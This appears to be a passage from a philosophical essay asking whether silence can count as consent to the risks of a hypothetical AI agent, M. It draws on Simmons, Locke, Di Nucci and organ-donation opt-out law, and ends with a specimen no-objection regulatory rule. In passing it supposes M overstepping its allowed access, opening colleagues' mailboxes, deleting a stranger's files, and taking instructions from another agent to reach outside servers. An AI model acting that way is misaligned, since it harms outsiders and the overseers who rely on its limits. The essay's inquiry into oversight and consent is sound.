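The word "could" has two senses here. In the weak sense, the stranger could have objected because nothing physically stopped her from writing to D. In the strong sense, a person could object only if she knew about the proposal and had a usable way to oppose it. The second premise is true of the stranger only in the weak sense, but the fourth is plausible only in the strong sense. The argument therefore fails for her, though it may work for people who received V's report and knew how to respond.

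Publication alone doesn't tell people that a report exists. D's best reply is that the law sometimes accepts public notice when nobody can find the people concerned. In Mullane v Central Hanover Bank (1950), the US Supreme Court let a bank rely on newspaper notices for trust beneficiaries it couldn't reasonably trace, but required it to write to those whose addresses it knew. The Court reasoned partly that those who received letters shared the others' interests, so their objections would protect everyone. D can't assume the same shared interests in M's case, because hospitals that receive V's report mainly want M to work well for them and have little reason to object on behalf of people who own web servers.

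D could make objecting easier by opening an inbox that anyone can write to for free. But Hume's account of tacit consent requires that something depend on people's choice, and nothing would if D would sell M regardless of what they wrote. The chairman needs the directors' permission to move the meeting, so a director who objects is withholding that permission. An objection sent to D's inbox is only a comment, so staying silent doesn't give D any right.

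The third premise, that nobody objected, may also be hard to establish. A patient might have complained to the hospital without D hearing about it, or a campaign group might have opposed all such agents without naming M. D could answer this with a public register of objections kept by an outsider, but the register would not cover people who set up servers after the objection period ended.

### Whether failing to object is agreeing

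Lackey's point that silent people may not agree is also a difficulty for the fourth premise. In Review of Democracy's *Listening for Silences* (2023), the political theorist Michael Freeden says that silences can signal tacit consent, but also holding back or simmering resentment. Similarly, in international law, a state's failure to react to a practice may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, but only if it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

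The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci gives the most thorough defence of the premise in *Consent ain’t anything*. He argues that a person who has access to dissent and doesn't dissent has consented, whatever she thinks. In one example, a driver asks her passenger which of two routes to take and promises to follow his decision. She gives him enough time and information, but he can't make up his mind, so she picks one when they reach the turning. Di Nucci thinks the passenger has consented to that route even though he never came to prefer it.

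This is persuasive in the passenger's case, because the driver asked him and would have done as he said. But Di Nucci's standard for access to dissent is demanding. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, the institution must have made a reasonable effort to inform her, and enough time must have passed. He imagines two women in Austria, Anna and Lena, who read one evening that the country has just begun to treat adults as organ donors unless they opt out. Anna decides not to opt out, while Lena wants to read more first. Both die in a car crash the next morning. On Di Nucci's view, neither has consented, because they didn't have enough time to make an informed decision. By that standard, the stranger's silence certainly isn't consent.

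Organ donation is also evidence of how much a default can matter. Di Nucci cites a 2003 comparison by Johnson and Goldstein of the Netherlands, where people had to sign up as donors, and Sweden, where they had to opt out. The effective consent rate was 27.5% in the Netherlands and 85.9% in Sweden. The two countries differ in other ways, but some of the gap probably comes from people who would ignore the form under either system.

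*Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs* (2011) argues that silence can be genuine consent, provided that people are fully informed about what it means and that objecting places almost no burden on them. The paper considers the objections that no system can guarantee that every citizen knows what silence means, and that opt-out systems exploit a common defect in how people make decisions. Douglas MacKay, a bioethicist, rejects the claim that opt-out systems secure people's actual consent.

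A compromise would be to presume consent but let the silent person show that she didn't give it. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of this kind. The compromise might work for a hospital that received a clear notice from D. The stranger could easily rebut the presumption by showing that nobody had told her about M, but she would first have to find out that someone had presumed her consent.

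The conclusion that the people M might harm "agreed" could mean either that they believe D's claim or that they accept the risk. Simmons separates consent as an attitude of approval from consent as an act that gives someone a right. An engineer might believe that M oversteps in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions and still refuse to have it on her own computer. If V gave only limited assurance, even someone who agreed with its conclusion would be agreeing only that V had found no material problem.

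### Five test cases

The hospital that bought M gave express consent when it signed the contract, but its silence may also count as consent later. Suppose the contract allows D to add tools to M after 30 days' written notice unless the hospital objects, and D gives notice of the web browser. If the hospital reads the notice and doesn't reply, it has consented, much as governments do when they don't object to changes in the shipping rules. Its consent would be less clear if it had come to depend on M for every referral and could object only by giving up M at once.

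A patient who books appointments through M may have ticked a box to accept the terms of use without reading them. Simmons thinks consent has to be deliberate, so her tick is weak evidence that she consented to anything unusual in the terms. Di Nucci is more willing to count the tick, but he thinks people can consent to more than they know without consenting to just anything. A plumber who finds that a repair will be unusually costly, for example, is expected to ask again. The patient's acceptance can cover M reading her referral letter to find the right clinic, but not forwarding the whole letter to an unrelated company. If she can't get an appointment without M, and going without treatment would be dangerous, Simmons's fifth condition also fails.

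Suppose an engineer at D knows that M has opened colleagues' mailboxes, but a confidentiality agreement forbids her from telling outsiders, and she could lose her job and shares if she does. Simmons says silence isn't consent if a director can object only by resigning and forfeiting company benefits, and the engineer is in a similar position. Even if she could speak without penalty, her silence wouldn't permit M to read other people's mail, because she has no right to give that permission.

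If a second verifier declines to comment when a journalist asks about M, it may be protecting a client's secrets, or it may never have examined M. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* quotes the philosopher Raz's definition, under which an omission can be consent only if the person believes that it will change what someone else is permitted or obliged to do, and that observers will understand it that way. A spokesperson who says "no comment" normally believes neither. The verifier could give D permission to use its name, but it has no power to accept risks for the public.

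The stranger's silence meets the fifth condition because nobody would punish her for objecting. It fails the first three because nobody told her that her consent was at issue, how to object, or by when. It also fails the fourth because she can't easily object to a sale she has never heard of.

### Accepting a risk on someone else's behalf

The hospital can give up its own right to complain about a corrupted database, but its consent doesn't extend to the stranger's server, even if D says the hospital accepted M's risks for everyone. Locke applied a similar principle to families. He wrote that a father is bound by his own promises but can't bind his children by them, because a grown son is as free as his father was.

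Some people have authority to accept risks for others. A parent can agree to an operation for a small child, and a company's director can accept a contract for the company. If the rules of the relationship allow it, a representative may accept by staying silent. But the authority has to exist beforehand, so the hospital doesn't become the stranger's representative just because she didn't object to it speaking for her.

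It also wouldn't help D if nearly everyone in her position agreed. If 999 of 1,000 server owners read V's report and accepted the risk, each would have given permission for her own server. Their agreement would be good evidence that many informed people find the risk tolerable, and a legislature might reasonably consider it, but it wouldn't be permission from the remaining owner.

### When society can't ask everyone

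Defenders of deemed acceptance can make the serious reply that D will never be able to sell M if it needs consent from everyone M might harm. Locke made the same point about governments, writing that everyone's consent is "next to impossible ever to be had" because illness and business keep people away and their opinions and interests conflict. Even if each of 1,000 people independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. One person could also veto a product that would help thousands of patients, or demand a large payment for agreeing.

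People also lawfully impose risks on others without asking, as drivers do to pedestrians and airlines do to those who live under their routes. It would be strange to forbid M because of its risk to strangers when the hospital's delivery vans pose a far greater one.

This argument is right that society can't require everyone's consent to every risk. But that is a reason to permit some risks without consent, not to treat silence as consent. Drivers may use the roads because a legislature has permitted it, set speed limits and required most drivers to carry insurance. A pedestrian who dislikes cars can vote for stricter rules and sue a careless driver who hits her. On Locke's account, a majority can bind the minority because every member first consented to join the community. D and the hospital aren't a majority in any community the stranger has joined.

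An authority could acquire the right to make such decisions in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses five accounts of legitimate political authority, and only one is based on consent. Another bases legitimacy on how far an authority leads people to fulfil duties they already have. Hume thought consent the "best and most sacred" foundation for government, but so rare that there must be others. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to revive tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. This is most plausible for a government that people know about and can openly oppose, and the stranger doesn't have that relationship with D.

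Debates about organ donation also separate permission from consent. Govert den Hartogh (2011), in *In the best interests of the deceased*, considers whether doctors could justify removing organs from someone who registered neither willingness nor refusal. One possible justification is an analogy with an unconscious emergency patient, whom doctors treat according to her best interests. If that justification succeeds, doctors could remove the organs without pretending that the dead person agreed.

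D might argue instead that the stranger would have agreed if asked, since M's benefits are large and her risk is small. Simmons says that a person's behaviour can sometimes show that she would have consented, without itself being consent. The philosopher Jean Hampton criticises appeals to hypothetical consent for implying a "Platonic conception of political authority", in which people of superior wisdom rule. If D decides what a reasonable server owner would accept, it substitutes its own judgement for the stranger's.

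In many American states, a person who knowingly accepts a risk can lose some or all of her right to damages. If a court treated the stranger's silence as acceptance, D could use that silence to reduce or defeat her claim after M had deleted her files. If an authority permitted the sale instead, she could ask who made the decision, challenge the reasons and still seek compensation.

### Alternatives to deemed acceptance

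An authority could permit or review products like M without treating anyone's silence as consent. The table compares four ways to do so.

| Arrangement | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An accountable body accepts the risk in a written decision | Someone weighs the benefits against the risk to outsiders, and a court or legislature can examine the reasons | Delay, or routine approvals by an overworked staff |
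| A publicly funded advocate examines the file and can object | Someone with access and expertise argues for people who don't know they are affected | The advocate may lack staff, or may represent people whose interests conflict |
| Anyone who proves the attestation wrong receives a reward | Outsiders have a reason to search for errors that officials miss | Challengers need access to the evidence, money for the work and a fair referee |
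| Acceptance expires unless the authority renews it | Official inaction ends the permission instead of extending it | Damage can occur before expiry, and renewal can become a formality |

Many American states already fund an advocate to represent households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. An advocate for people exposed to AI agents could see M's confidential logs without D having to publish them. She could also compare several developers' products, which no single server owner has reason to do. But she would act under a law, not with the stranger's permission, so her decision not to object wouldn't be the stranger's consent either.

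Rewards for successful challenges suffer from the verifier's dilemma, because the fewer attestations are wrong, the less a challenger can expect to earn by checking them. Suppose a serious challenge costs $50,000 to prepare, 5% of attestations are badly wrong, and a challenger who examines a wrong one finds the error half the time. She would spend $2 million on 40 attempts and win one of them on average, so the reward would have to exceed $2 million. Few individuals could afford to keep losing until they won. A salaried advocate can keep checking even when nearly all attestations are correct, which makes her a better first line of defence. Rewards would be a useful addition for errors that outsiders can prove cheaply, such as a published total that doesn't match the published logs.

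When a product could do irreversible damage to outsiders, a written decision by an accountable body is worth the delay. An advocate would make that decision better informed, and an expiry date would limit how long a mistake could last. If the harm is small and reversible, an authority could reasonably let a product go ahead when nobody objects, as long as the rule states what silence means.

### A specimen no-objection rule

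The following rule assumes that a legislature has created a public office and an independent advocate, with enough staff to read the files. It applies only to uses in which M isn't expected to be able to do irreversible damage to outsiders. If M had a web browser that could reach the stranger's server, its use would require the office's written approval instead.

> D must publish a notice in plain language that names M, lists the kinds of system it can reach, describes the harm it could do and explains how to object. D must send the notice to its customers, the advocate and major hosting companies, which must forward it to their own customers. D must also give the office and the advocate V's full report, the criteria, M's exact configuration, all known oversteps, any access that D refused and what D paid V, and must publish the same file, except for redactions that the office approves and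 explains. Anyone may object, free of charge and without showing that M has harmed or threatened her, within 60 days of the date on which the office confirms that the file is complete and D has sent the notices. If D changes the file or the configuration, the 60 days start again. D's employees and verifiers may give the office confidential information, and D may not penalise them for it. If an objection gives reasons, D may not sell M for this use until the office has answered it in a published decision. If nobody objects and the advocate certifies that it has examined the file, D may sell M for this use, but nobody's silence counts as consent to harm or limits anyone's right to sue. Anyone may object later on the basis of new evidence, and the office may suspend sales while it investigates. The permission ends after 12 months, or earlier if D changes the configuration or M damages an outsider's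 system.

The clause on notice is based partly on organ donation. England and the Netherlands both ran public campaigns when they moved to opt-out systems, according to *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation*. Those campaigns had the advantage of asking every adult one memorable question. If fifty developers sent notices through hosting companies every month, the stranger might soon delete them all unread. Clause 6 therefore doesn't let D proceed on the public's silence alone, and requires the advocate to examine the file.

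A hospital that read and understood the notice could satisfy all five of Simmons's conditions. If the rule included a request for consent, the hospital's silence might count as consent. Clause 6 deliberately includes no such request, because the same notice would also go to people who never opened it, and the office couldn't tell the two groups apart.

The rule also wouldn't establish that D's claim is true, since D, V and the advocate might all rely on the same incomplete logs.

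A notice also cannot warn people about a danger that nobody has foreseen. Suppose M has no browser, but another hospital agent with a browser starts taking instructions from M, and together they reach the stranger's server. The stranger might have read the notice carefully and seen no reason to object. Clause 7 would end D's permission after the damage, and clause 6 would preserve her right to sue, but neither would restore her files.

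The rule would also let D proceed even if no official had decided that the benefits to hospitals justify the risk to outsiders. The advocate would certify only that it had examined the file, and the office would publish reasons only if someone objected. If the legislature wanted that judgement made for every product, it would have to require a named official to make it in writing, even when nobody objected.
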